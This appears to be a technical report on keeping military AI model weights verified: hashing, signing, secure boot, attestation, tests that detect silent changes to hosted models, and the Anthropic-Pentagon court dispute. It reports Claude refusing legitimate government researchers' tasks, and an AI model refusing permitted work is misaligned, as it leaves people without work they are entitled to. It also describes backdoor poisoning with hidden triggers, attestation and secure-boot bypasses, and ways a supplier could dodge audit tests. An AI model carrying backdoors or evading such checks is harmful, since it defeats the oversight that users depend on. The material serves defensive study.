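The authority must check that the hash of the file it signs matches the hash the assessors computed themselves, because a genuine signature does not prove that the file's contents are right. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, intruders slipped their code into the company's build system, and the company signed the infected updates itself.

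Private keys belong in a hardware security module, a device that makes signatures without releasing the key. NSA recommends storing hash values in such a module or another secure vault, away from the archived model, so that an intruder who reaches one can't change both. It also recommends that access to the weights require two people. The same rule makes sense for signing. Suppose three officials hold separate keys, any two must sign, and each key has a 1% chance of theft in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of losing two or more is

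3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

With a single key it would be 1%. The real improvement is probably smaller, because an intruder who reaches one official's key may well reach another's.

### Read-only storage and secure boot

In service, the weights should be kept in storage that the running program can read but not write, ideally with a physical switch that blocks writing. The software should also omit the code that calculates gradients and updates weights. An accidental switch to training would then fail, and an intruder would have to supply their own training code. These protections make the weights harder to change, but they don't show that the weights are unchanged, since an administrator may be able to disable the protections.

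Secure boot checks each program before it runs. On a drone it might work as follows:

1. At the factory, the manufacturer burns the hash of a public key into the processor, where nobody can alter it.
2. At power-on, fixed code in the processor uses that key to check the boot loader, the small program that starts everything else.
3. The boot loader checks the operating system.
4. The operating system checks the inference software.
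5. The inference software checks the signatures on the manifest, then hashes the weights and settings and compares them with the list.

If any check fails, the next program doesn't start. NSA's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025) explains that on ordinary PCs and servers, Secure Boot enforces a policy based on certificates and hashes that vendors have placed in its data stores. Those entries cover the boot software. Unless the programme adds its own check, which is easy to overlook, a server can pass Secure Boot and then load any weights.

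The chain can also be bypassed if its keys leak or the programs it approves have flaws. Cyber Security News' *CISA Releases Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot on Enterprise Devices* lists PKFail, BlackLotus and BootHole as known Secure Boot bypasses. In PKFail, manufacturers had shipped computers with a test key whose private half had leaked. BootHole and BlackLotus exploited flaws in validly signed boot software. A force can reduce this exposure by removing vendors' entries it doesn't need and installing its own keys. *NSA Technical Report*, a notice from New Zealand's cyber security centre (NCSC-NZ), encourages administrators to customise Secure Boot in this way, instead of turning it off, when it causes compatibility problems.

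An intruder might also install an old model together with the manifest that the authority once signed for it, and all the hashes and signatures would be correct. To block this, each manifest can carry a version number, and the processor can keep a counter that only goes up. Start-up then fails if the manifest's number is below the counter. This would also block a legitimate rollback, so the authority has to name the earlier model as a permitted fallback in the current manifest or sign a new manifest for it with a higher number.

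### Attestation

Secure boot enforces the match on one machine, but a commander or inspector elsewhere can't see that it did so. Attestation gives them a signed report from the hardware. Before each program starts the next, it adds the next program's hash h to a protected register R:

R ← H(R ‖ h)

A later program can add to the register but can't restore an earlier value until the machine restarts, so R records everything that loaded, in order. The person checking sends a fresh random number r, called a nonce. The hardware then uses a private key stored inside it to sign the result:

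report = Sign(device key, R ‖ model hash ‖ r)

An old report would contain the wrong nonce, so an intruder can't record a good one and play it back later.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the equivalent for a server. An Intel processor reports on the virtual machine, while the NVIDIA graphics processor reports on itself and releases its session keys only after the chain of signatures is verified. A headquarters could similarly enforce the match by keeping the weights encrypted and giving the decryption key only to a server that reports running the approved software.

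Attestation reports typically cover the software present at launch, but the weights often load afterwards, so the software has to hash them and include the result. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that does this for a frozen language model and its adapter. The system computes the model's hash once at start-up and reuses it for later reports, so the hash can't reveal changes made after start-up. It also signs a statement that links the model, system prompt and input to each output, which would let an investigator establish which model and prompt produced a disputed summary.

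Attestation depends on the hardware key staying secret. Spoczynski and Melara list several ways to defeat attestation, including altered firmware that reports false measurements and physical attacks that extract the key. An intruder who has modified a drone might also forward the challenge to an unmodified drone and return that drone's answer. A ground crew can prevent this by connecting to the drone directly by cable before take-off and after landing, and comparing the key in the report with the key recorded for that airframe.

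### Changes after the check

Suppose a server spends 33 minutes hashing a model on disk and then reads the file again to load it. An intruder who replaces the first piece in the second minute, after it has been hashed, gets the altered piece into service even though the check succeeds. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use attack. The server can avoid it by reading each piece into protected memory once, hashing that copy and loading the model from it. The Linux feature dm-verity uses a hash tree to check blocks of stored data as the computer reads them.

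Large models create another opportunity for tampering when one processor checks the weights and then sends them to another to run. Spoczynski and Melara propose hashing the weights on the graphics processor itself, which they say would cut the time from minutes to seconds. In October 2025 they said that tamper-proof verification and hardware attestation for their design still depended on future Intel hardware. The Blackwell set-up described above removes much of this risk by encrypting the link between the processors and protecting the weights in the graphics processor's memory.

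Software faults and radiation can still alter weights in memory, so NSA recommends continuous scans for tampering. On the drone, a 0.1-second check every minute takes only about 0.2% of one core's time. The language model's server could check one of the model's 1,024 pieces every 30 seconds and cover the whole model in about eight and a half hours. It would miss a change if someone altered a piece and restored it between checks.

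These checks must examine the weights in memory, because the file on disk may still be correct even when the weights in memory have changed. Inference software often rearranges weights when it loads them, which gives the copy in memory a different hash. Engineers therefore have to record a second reference hash from the loaded model during the assessment.

Behaviour tests are a weaker alternative to hashing the weights. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2026) points out that weights can be altered during storage or transfer, and that a change to a few of them may have little noticeable effect. After such a change, the drone could report correctly on every stored test frame and still miss one type of launcher. But test frames can reveal a faulty processor that gives wrong outputs from correct weights, which a hash of the weights would not show.

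Each check should leave a log entry with the time, device, manifest version, result and action taken. Each entry can include the hash of the previous one, so that later edits can be detected. A person with full control of the computer could still rewrite the entire chain, so the drone should send its latest hash to a separate computer after each flight. The NSA similarly advises keeping logs in backup storage that nobody can change. If the drone's memory passed a check at 10:00 and failed at 10:01, investigators would know which minute of reports to distrust, whereas with one check per flight they would have to distrust the whole flight.

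### What to do about a mismatch

A mismatch can come from an attack, a damaged file or an administrator's mistake, and the hash doesn't show which. The system can stop the model, return to a verified copy or carry on with a warning. The best choice depends on how dangerous an altered model would be and what would happen if the model stopped.

| Situation | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters language model | Stop, then restore a verified copy | Staff can read the reports themselves for an hour |
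| Reconnaissance drone before take-off | Load a verified spare; ground the drone if that fails | A late flight usually costs less than false reports |
| Reconnaissance drone in flight | Load the spare; if that fails, stop reporting vehicles and fly home | The aircraft can fly without the vehicle model |
| Attack munition in flight | Disarm, or divert to a planned safe point | The munition keeps moving when its model stops |
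| Interceptor defending a ship | Perhaps continue, with a warning | Stopping may mean that the incoming missile hits |

Stopping the staff tool is safe and causes little disruption. Staff would lose no time if it kept running with a warning, but people who see a warning every day soon ignore it, and a false summary can spread through other documents before anyone traces it.

A munition in flight has no such neutral option, because it still comes down somewhere if its computer shuts the model down. Crews should therefore complete the full check before launch, and designers should decide in advance what happens if a later check fails. A spare copy of the model may help. At 250 metres per second, the munition travels 25 metres while its computer hashes a 50 MB spare, and farther while loading it. If the spare also fails, an attack munition should disarm, because nobody can predict what it will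 then treat as a target.

The interceptor is the hardest case. Suppose that nine in ten mismatches detected in flight are harmless memory errors and that an intact interceptor hits 80% of the time. Even if every harmful alteration causes a miss, interceptors that continue after a mismatch will hit about 72% of the time, while those that shut down will never hit. This justifies continuing only if no airliner or friendly aircraft is nearby and the nine-in-ten figure still holds when an enemy is tampering with the system.

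A strict rule also gives an enemy an easy way to disable the fleet. If every mismatch grounds a drone, an intruder can ground one by corrupting a single byte of its model. Verified spare copies of the model on separate read-only storage make this harder. The response to a mismatch is part of how the system behaves, so testers should trigger mismatches during the assessment and confirm that the system responds as specified in the approval.

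### Stolen keys, outdated lists and approved faults

Anyone who steals the signing keys can sign a manifest for any model, and every drone will accept it. The force then has to revoke the stolen keys, re-sign its genuine manifests with new ones, and send every unit the new manifests and the keys for checking them. Keeping a record of genuine signatures separate from the signing keys helps the force find forgeries. The Coalition for Secure AI describes short-lived signing certificates as an emerging way to limit the damage. But a unit that checks a signature months later needs reliable evidence of when it was made, which is difficult for a drone whose clock may be wrong. Equipment that will serve for decades should also let the force change the signature method, since someone with a large quantum computer might eventually be able to forge the types of signature in common use.

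Withdrawing a key or model works only if units hear about it. If units receive a new approval list every 30 days, a withdrawal will take 15 days on average to reach them and 30 at worst, or longer if a unit is out of contact. That unit may run a withdrawn model or reject a replacement that isn't on its list. Boot software has the same problem. In December 2025, NSA reported that industry was moving from signing certificates issued in 2011, which were nearing expiry, to new ones issued in 2023. A computer stored in a depot during those years may lack the 2023 certificates and therefore reject newer boot software.

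An expiry date on the list forces units to update it, but it could also ground the drones of a unit that the enemy has cut off. Sending withdrawals separately may work better. A notice with one hash and one signature takes about 100 bytes, which a slow radio link of 1,200 bits per second can carry in under a second. A new 50 MB model would take almost four days over the same link. The unit can therefore learn that its model is unsafe long before a replacement arrives, and it needs standing orders for that period. The unit might go back to an earlier approved model, or have a person check every report.

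None of these mechanisms detects a fault that was already in the model when testers assessed it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes backdoor poisoning, in which an attacker makes a model misbehave when a hidden trigger is present but perform normally otherwise. If the trigger is a particular pattern painted on a vehicle roof, testers could run 300 trials without that pattern, see no failures, and learn nothing about the backdoor. The authority then signs the backdoored model, secure boot protects it, and attestation correctly reports that every drone has it. Once someone discovers the backdoor, the force can search its logs for the model's hash to find every affected unit, as long as the logs are complete.

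### Could attestation show other states what a weapon runs?

Hashes could support a limited promise between states. One state could give an inspector the hash of its drone's model without revealing the weights, and the inspector could later check that a drone still contains that model. This would show that the model hadn't changed, but not what the drone attacks unless the inspector had also tested the model. Few states would let a rival study a weapon closely enough to learn how to deceive it.

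Earlier arms control relied on physical signs. The Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles had identical first stages, but only the SS-20 was banned, so inspectors told them apart by their neutron signatures. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* contrasts these missiles with AI models, whose weights and code give no outside sign of whether a model will escalate a conflict or disobey an order.

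*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, which would observe the data going in and out and sign claims about the chip's work. The enclosure would erase the signing key if anyone tried to open it. The design would be open source so that rival states could inspect it, and it would have to withstand their attacks.

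The proposal mostly concerns data centres. It describes use in drones and other military systems as more speculative, and says that ensuring nobody can swap out the chip in a conflict is "a very difficult problem". A sealed chip can report truthfully on its own model while another computer steers the drone. Inspectors could open a sample of aircraft to check for this. If a state had rewired 50 of 1,000 drones, inspectors who opened 50 at random would have about a 93% chance of finding at least one. But the result would apply only to the day of the inspection, because the state could start replacing chips afterwards.

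Other features of the design would be hard for a military to accept. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the second processor could require regular firmware updates, for example every three months, and block the chip if none arrives. A besieged unit might lose the use of its drones because it missed an update, and whoever controlled the updates would have power over another state's weapons. The enclosure could also permanently disable the chip when it detects tampering, so shell fragments or a hard landing might disable a drone that otherwise still worked. States might accept such hardware more readily in training centres, which stay in one place and are open to inspectors' visits.

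## When a supplier owns or hosts the model

A force can hash a model only if it can read the weight files. Commercial suppliers often don't share those files, because anyone with a copy could run the model without paying. The headquarters in the earlier example may therefore have to rely on a contract, the server operator, and tests of the model's answers.

### Where the weights are kept

The supplier can give the force the weights to run on its own hardware. A contractor can instead run them in an accredited cloud data centre. Or the force can send questions to the supplier's service and get back only text.

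| Arrangement | Who can change the model | Who would notice | What the contract must fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights on military hardware | The force's administrators, or an intruder | The force, by checking hashes | The exact files delivered; rights to test, convert and keep them; how long the supplier will support them |
| Accredited cloud run by a contractor | The contractor, including its staff who control prompts and settings | The contractor; the force too, if it can see hashes or attestation reports | Written consent for each change; access to logs; a separate copy for testers; the old version kept ready |
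| Supplier's own service | The supplier, at any time | The supplier; the force only through changed answers | A pinned version; notice and consent; a retirement date; test access; a retained copy |

The force has the most control when it runs the weights on its own hardware, but it must then provide the processors and staff. If it uses the supplier's service, it doesn't have to provide either, but the supplier can switch the model off or replace it overnight under the same name. A contractor's cloud falls between the two, but if the contractor can load new weights without a military signature, the force is little better off than with the supplier's service.

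### What the contract should fix

Pinning a version means asking for one named release instead of whatever is newest. A supplier could still round the weights to 8 bits or replace a filter without changing the name. The contract should therefore define a version as the whole assessed configuration, including the number format, serving software, system prompt and filters, and require consent for any change to it.

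A supplier's notice that it will retire a model has to be at least as long as re-assessment of the replacement. If the supplier gives 90 days' notice and re-assessment takes 120, the headquarters has no approved model for 30 days. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that a single security authorisation at the Pentagon can take 12 to 18 months, while suppliers update their leading models every few months. A model that its supplier retires a year after release could be gone before the authorisation arrives. The Pentagon's own strategy nevertheless requires adoption of leading models within 30 days of release.

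Suppliers will want an exception for emergencies, such as a flaw that lets users extract secret documents. A reasonable clause would let the supplier warn the force and recommend suspension, but leave the force to decide when to stop the model and what to load instead. The supplier shouldn't be able to substitute a new version without the force's consent, even for an urgent repair.

Testers need access to the configuration that staff use, with enough queries to run statistical tests. They also need the right to publish their results within the government. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon currently relies on benchmarks that vendors provide, so this access would be valuable.

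A retained copy lets investigators rerun the query behind a disputed answer after the supplier has moved to a newer model. If the supplier won't give the force a copy, a third party could hold an encrypted one and release it on agreed conditions, for example if the supplier goes bankrupt. The copy should include the serving software, and someone should start it up once a year to confirm that it still runs.

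### Testing a hosted model from outside

The force also needs a way to detect breaches of the contract. The simplest method is to send the model the same prompts every day and compare its answers with stored ones. Exact comparison works badly because batching requests can change the wording of an answer even when the model is the same.

Answers vary less when prompts call for short, fixed responses. Suppose a tester sends 1,000 multiple-choice questions and ordinary variation changes about 10 answers from one day to the next. A silent update that changes another 10 brings the total to about 20. If the tester raises an alarm at 16 or more changed answers, the test will catch this update about 84% of the time and give a false alarm about 5% of the time when there has been no update. These figures assume that the answers vary independently.

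*Model Equality Testing* (2024), by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, compares whole distributions of answers instead. The tester collects one set of answers from a trusted copy of the model and another from the hosted service, using the same prompts, and asks whether both sets could have come from the same model. The test is based on the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

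Here x and x′ are two answers from the trusted copy, y and y′ are two from the service, E is an average, and k measures how similar two answers are. A simple choice of k counts the positions at which two texts match. With that choice, the formula reduces to

MMD² = Σ (Pᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(a))²

summed over every position i and symbol a, where P and Q are the frequencies of each symbol in the two sets. If the trusted copy answers a one-word question "yes" 70% of the time and the service does so 60% of the time, the result is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. Small samples produce some difference by chance, so the tester needs a threshold. One way to set it is to pool the answers, shuffle them into two random groups many times, and raise an alarm only if the real difference exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones.

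Gao and colleagues' test, using an average of 10 samples per prompt, had a median power (the probability of detecting a real change) of 77.4% across alterations that included compression, fine-tuning and watermarks (hidden statistical patterns in the text). They then tested 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and found that 11 gave answers with a different distribution from those of Meta's published weights. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, chance would explain only one or two of these. A different number format or a software fault can also shift the distribution, so the result doesn't show that the 11 companies were cheating.

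Repeated testing needs a stricter threshold. If a tester checks an unchanged model every day using a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is about 79%. Dividing the daily rate by 30 keeps that chance below 5%, but the tester then needs more samples per test to detect the same change.

Later methods need fewer queries or are harder to evade. Zhu and colleagues' *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) sends each prompt once to the service and several times to a trusted copy of the model, then scores the answers and ranks the service's answer among the copy's. If the models are the same, the service's answer is equally likely to take any rank, so ranks that cluster at one end suggest a change. The queries can look like ordinary use, which makes it harder for a dishonest supplier to recognise the test and answer it with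 the assessed model.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), by Chauvin and colleagues, uses the probabilities that some services report with their text. Averaging these for a single output token was enough to detect one step of fine-tuning, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. Many services hide the probabilities, so military buyers should ask for them in the contract.

In 2026 Chauvin and colleagues proposed a method for services that return only text, in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. It looks for prompts on which two first tokens are nearly tied, because a slight change in the weights can then tip the balance. Suppose two tokens have equal scores and an update moves them 0.1 apart. At a temperature of 0.1, the favoured token's probability rises from 50% to

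1 / (1 + exp(−0.1/0.1)) ≈ 73%

A hundred samples would usually reveal that. But a new processor or compiler can also change the output when the model's top choices are nearly tied, so an alarm shows only that something in the configuration has changed.

All these tests can miss changes that matter. The position-matching test can't distinguish a model that answers "tanks north" or "trucks south" equally often from one that answers "tanks south" or "trucks north" equally often, because both models produce each word with the same frequency in each position. The tests are also unlikely to find a backdoor whose trigger is absent from the prompts. A supplier could also send only some requests to a different model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai and colleagues, 2025) identifies this as a weakness of tests that examine only text. If the supplier diverts 10% of requests, the difference in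 frequencies shrinks to a tenth and MMD² to a hundredth, so the tester needs roughly 100 times as many samples.

When a model is closed, the force has no trusted copy to compare with, so testers must collect a large set of answers during the assessment and use those as the reference. They can then detect a change after the assessment, but they can't show that the supplier provided the model it had promised.

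### Claude in the Maven Smart System

The best-documented case of a military using a supplier's model involves Claude, a family of language models from the American company Anthropic. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Claude in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. Kane and Chaudhry report that Claude helped generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The command accessed Claude through the Maven Smart System, a platform that combines sensor data with tools for choosing targets.

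Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, explain that the data company Palantir owns the platform it licenses to the military, although taxpayers funded its development. Anthropic controls Claude's training, but a platform owner can typically change the prompts, tools and data around a model. A check on the weights alone would miss such changes.

Little public evidence exists on how well the combination worked. The latest published accuracy figures for Maven are from 2024, before the campaign. In evaluations by the 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. These figures measure object recognition, which isn't what a language model mainly does. Kane and Chaudhry conclude that nobody can say how many of Maven's identifications during the campaign were correct.

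### How the dispute began

The fullest public record is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Since March 2025 the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, through Anthropic's partners. The terms of use barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law didn't account for what AI could do in surveillance.

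On 24 February 2026 Secretary Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, but it refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk. He also barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with it, an order that the government later conceded had no basis in statute. The formal designations followed on 3 March, under two separate laws.

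### The Pentagon's concern and Anthropic's reply

Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Anthropic, set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of an operation, that the model could degrade as the company introduced new data, and that it might contain hidden biases or backdoors. Michael objected to Anthropic having what he called an approval role in operations. By his account, Anthropic's leaders had said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Anthropic had told the Pentagon before the designation that it did not object to that use.

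Commanders have reason to worry about a tool failing in the middle of an operation that depends on it, because people may die whatever the supplier's motives. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon on similar grounds, arguing that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, replied in a sworn declaration that a deployed Claude model is static and that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut it down once it is running in a national security system. He added that the company can't see the military's prompts or patch Claude like ordinary software. A change requires a new model that completely replaces the old one, and cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new model before approving it. In this report's terms, he was describing frozen weights in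 an accredited cloud. Axios' *Anthropic* summarised a later filing as a statement that the company has no "kill switch".

The government didn't rebut this evidence, and changed its argument. On 17 March Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it before or during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk from updates, and government lawyers later said that real-time access wasn't the Pentagon's true concern. They now feared that Anthropic would "poison" a future version before delivering it.

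Freezing addresses the original worry well if the declaration is accurate and the host prevents changes. It only partly addresses the worry about poisoned updates. A force can keep the old version or test the new one first, but ordinary tests are unlikely to find a well-hidden backdoor in any supplier's model. A static model doesn't degrade by absorbing new data, as Michael suggested, but it is still subject to drift.

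### The ruling against one designation

On 27 August 2026 Lin set aside the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252. That law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions to, or otherwise subvert a national security system. She read it as aimed at covert acts, not at a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining ground was its distrust of the company. She found no reasonable basis for suspecting sabotage.

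She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company due process. The Pentagon had also broken its own procedures. Its rules require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael had written this assessment while negotiating the contract. On 4 March, two days after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat in his memorandum, he emailed the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

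Lin rejected some of Anthropic's claims, including its claim that the president had exceeded his powers and its claims against several agencies. She also accepted that the Pentagon may choose another supplier. Her most useful observation for a buyer of AI may be that the Pentagon hadn't explained in its record why testing each model before deployment would be inadequate. A force that distrusts an update should be able to identify what its checks can't test.

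### The ruling that upheld the other

The second designation rested on 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law on supply chain security. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon could choose its contractors but argued that Congress had meant this law to stop deliberate sabotage by hostile actors. In April, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation. On 25 September, the court upheld the designation by two votes to one, in an opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas that Judge Neomi Rao joined.

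The majority relied on the law's wording, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. The National Law Review explains that the judges counted training as manipulation because Anthropic uses it to stop Claude from performing certain tasks. On their reading, the supplier's motive doesn't matter. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* adds that the judges found a risk even if Anthropic couldn't access a model after deployment.

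As evidence, the court cited occasions when Claude had refused tasks from government users. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) mentions refusals to answer researchers at one agency. This appears to be the incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had also considered. If so, the refusals came from the general commercial version of Claude, not from Claude Gov. They show that Anthropic's training can block legitimate work, but they are weak evidence of how often the military's version would refuse such work.

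The majority also found that the Pentagon acted because of a contract term, not Anthropic's views on regulation. It accepted the Pentagon's decision to make a "clean break" instead of reviewing each system that used Claude, and treated the Pentagon's failure to follow the law's notice procedures as harmless. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, quotes Katsas's view that the president and the secretary must decide how to balance the competing risks.

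Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" takes its meaning from the words before it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and so covers only subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that a broader reading would let the government label any contractor a risk for enforcing lawful restrictions in good faith.

The majority has a point that a refusal during an operation does the same harm whatever the supplier's intent. But its reading hardly distinguishes between AI suppliers, because they generally train their models to refuse some requests. The National Law Review notes that the reading could also cover a developer simply because it can push software updates. That gives suppliers a reason to deliver models they can't alter, although having no access after deployment didn't protect Anthropic.

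### Removal and later proceedings

The two rulings can both stand because they concern different laws. The California court's permanent injunction blocks the § 3252 designation, while the § 4713 designation still lets the Pentagon exclude Claude from its contracts. In March, the Pentagon's chief information officer had ordered Claude removed within 180 days, and Mondaq gives 30 September as the deadline for ending all Anthropic-related activities. Contractors need to act only when a contracting officer directs them to in writing.

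In late October, Toh and Mullins wrote that the military was relying more on OpenAI's models but reportedly still struggling to remove Claude from critical systems, and that it was unclear whether it had found an adequate replacement. The military had already raised the number of suppliers authorised for its most highly classified networks from one to eight in May, but testing the replacements is a separate problem.

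Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, if necessary before all its judges. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported that the administration opposed the petition on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided whether to rehear the case when he wrote on 20 November.

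### Behaviour trained in before delivery

Freezing the weights limits what anyone can change after delivery. It can't settle a disagreement about how the supplier trained the model, and a model that tended to refuse requests when it was approved will still tend to refuse them in service.

Contract terms and trained behaviour can also differ. Anthropic's two limits were terms of use, and Lin found that the company had no technical means of enforcing them. Courthouse News reported that at the hearing in May, Katsas asked why Anthropic couldn't build the limit on autonomous warfare into the model, and the company's lawyer answered that this wasn't currently possible. So Claude might perform a task that the contract forbids. A model might also refuse a task that its contract allows, because a contract for "all lawful uses" doesn't remove any of the model's trained refusals. In June, Trump's memorandum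 on military AI ordered the Pentagon to end contracts with companies that limit how it uses their technology. That removes contractual limits, but a replacement model may still refuse lawful requests.

Testers can look for refusals before approval. If a model refuses one lawful request in 200, testers who try 600 representative tasks have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one refusal. They should include the tasks most likely to provoke refusals, such as questions about pathogens or explosives, and vary the wording, since a model may answer one version of a question and refuse another. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Katsas's worry that the model would still be unpredictable. Testing can't remove that worry, but it can show whether refusals are rare enough to plan around.

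If the model refuses too often, the force can exclude the tasks it refuses from the approved uses, choose another supplier, or ask for a version with different training. Claude Gov was itself a version for national security users. Any version with different training has new weights, so testers would have to check whether the training that reduced refusals also made the model less accurate or more willing to follow an unlawful request.

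## What freezing costs in operations

A frozen model processes inputs the same way throughout its service, while the weather, the sensors and the enemy's equipment change. The resulting loss in performance comes partly from the fixed weights and partly from slow approval of replacements. Faster re-assessment reduces only the loss from slow approval, so a force has to separate the two to measure the effect of freezing.

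### How accuracy falls while the weights stay the same

A model's accuracy in service depends on the conditions it meets. If q(c) is the share of vehicles that appear in condition c, and a(c) is the share of those that the model identifies correctly, its overall accuracy is

A = Σ q(c) a(c)

Suppose a model identifies 65% of vehicles on bare ground and 30% on snow. In October, when 5% of the vehicles are on snow, its overall accuracy is 63%. In January, when 60% are on snow, its overall accuracy falls to 44%, even though its accuracy in each condition has not changed. Accuracy can also fall within a condition, for example when an enemy repaints its trucks. A camera can show that there is more snow, but it can't show that the model has stopped recognising the trucks.

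Many causes of drift are gradual. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, mentions dirt on a sensor and slow changes in the landscape. It also says that even a sensor software update can shift the data, and that a model trained without images from freezing weather will not be accurate in those conditions.

The best-known military figures come from Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the Maven Smart System. Overall, Maven identified objects with 60% accuracy, against 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell to 30% for tanks in snow, according to Bloomberg figures that York (2024), in *NYT*, relayed for the Kyiv Independent. Air Force Times gives a figure below 30% for bad weather and poor visibility. Neither article gives the analysts' score in snow, so some of the fall may be because snow makes the task harder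 for everyone. All these numbers date from 2024 or earlier and describe software that has probably changed since. They can't be compared with the 80% that Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports from the project's first combat trials, because the task there was to tell apart people, vehicles and types of building.

An experimental US Air Force targeting program did worse when its sensor changed. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a 2021 Defense One article, quotes Major General Daniel Simpson's account of the test. The program first received data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle. When it then received data from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25% of the time, though its confidence scores implied 90%. Since the sensor, the angle and the number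 of missiles all changed together, the test can't show which change caused the drop in accuracy.

Measured figures from 2025 and 2026 are scarce. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025) reports that recognition software works at up to 2 kilometres in the best conditions and about 1 kilometre on average in combat. In March 2026 Ihor Matviyuk, director of a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half" of targets because the rest are camouflaged. This is one manufacturer's estimate, but he had little commercial reason to understate it.

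A moving front can also make a model less useful. In 2022 a volunteer team that later joined Ukraine's defence ministry trained models to track Russian columns, using footage from fixed cameras beside main roads. When the Russians withdrew from northern Ukraine, traffic on those roads stopped and the models lost much of their value, CSIS reports. The team had to start again with drone footage, in which vehicles appeared at different angles, sizes and resolutions.

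### The fixed model as a fixed target

Unlike snow, an enemy deliberately tries to fool cameras. Both armies in Ukraine use inflatable tanks, false artillery and camouflage, which confuse recognition software as well as people. CSIS also says AI can see through some disguises that fool people. Both claims can be true at different times, because each side changes its disguises once it learns what the other can detect.

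An enemy who captures a drone may be able to study its frozen model at leisure, and any disguise that fools it will then work against the whole fleet. Suppose each disguise has a 1% chance of working, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of n disguises works is

1 − (1 − 0.01)ⁿ

If each disguise has an independent 1% chance of fooling the model, an enemy who tries 300 of them has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. The enemy would lose vehicles and crews by trying them in battle, but testing them on a captured copy of the model takes only time. The 1% bound on the failure rate that testers get from 300 clean trials therefore gives little protection against an opponent who can search for the exceptions.

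Ukrainian companies encrypt the software on their drones for this reason. CSIS reports that an adversary can copy the hardware within weeks, but that encryption makes the software much slower to reproduce. The delay gives the force time to prepare the next model, but encryption can't hide how the drone behaves in front of the enemy's vehicles.

Jamming makes the weights on board matter more. When the enemy cuts the radio link, an operator can't correct the drone's reports and nobody can send it a new model, so it has to finish the flight with whatever it carried at take-off. Some drones do without the link. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) describes the Russian Tyuvik, an attack drone that entered serial production in May 2025. Its developers claim it can strike autonomously once an operator has chosen the target, and Russian drone experts say it steers by pre-loaded maps and image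 recognition.

### How often systems change in Ukraine

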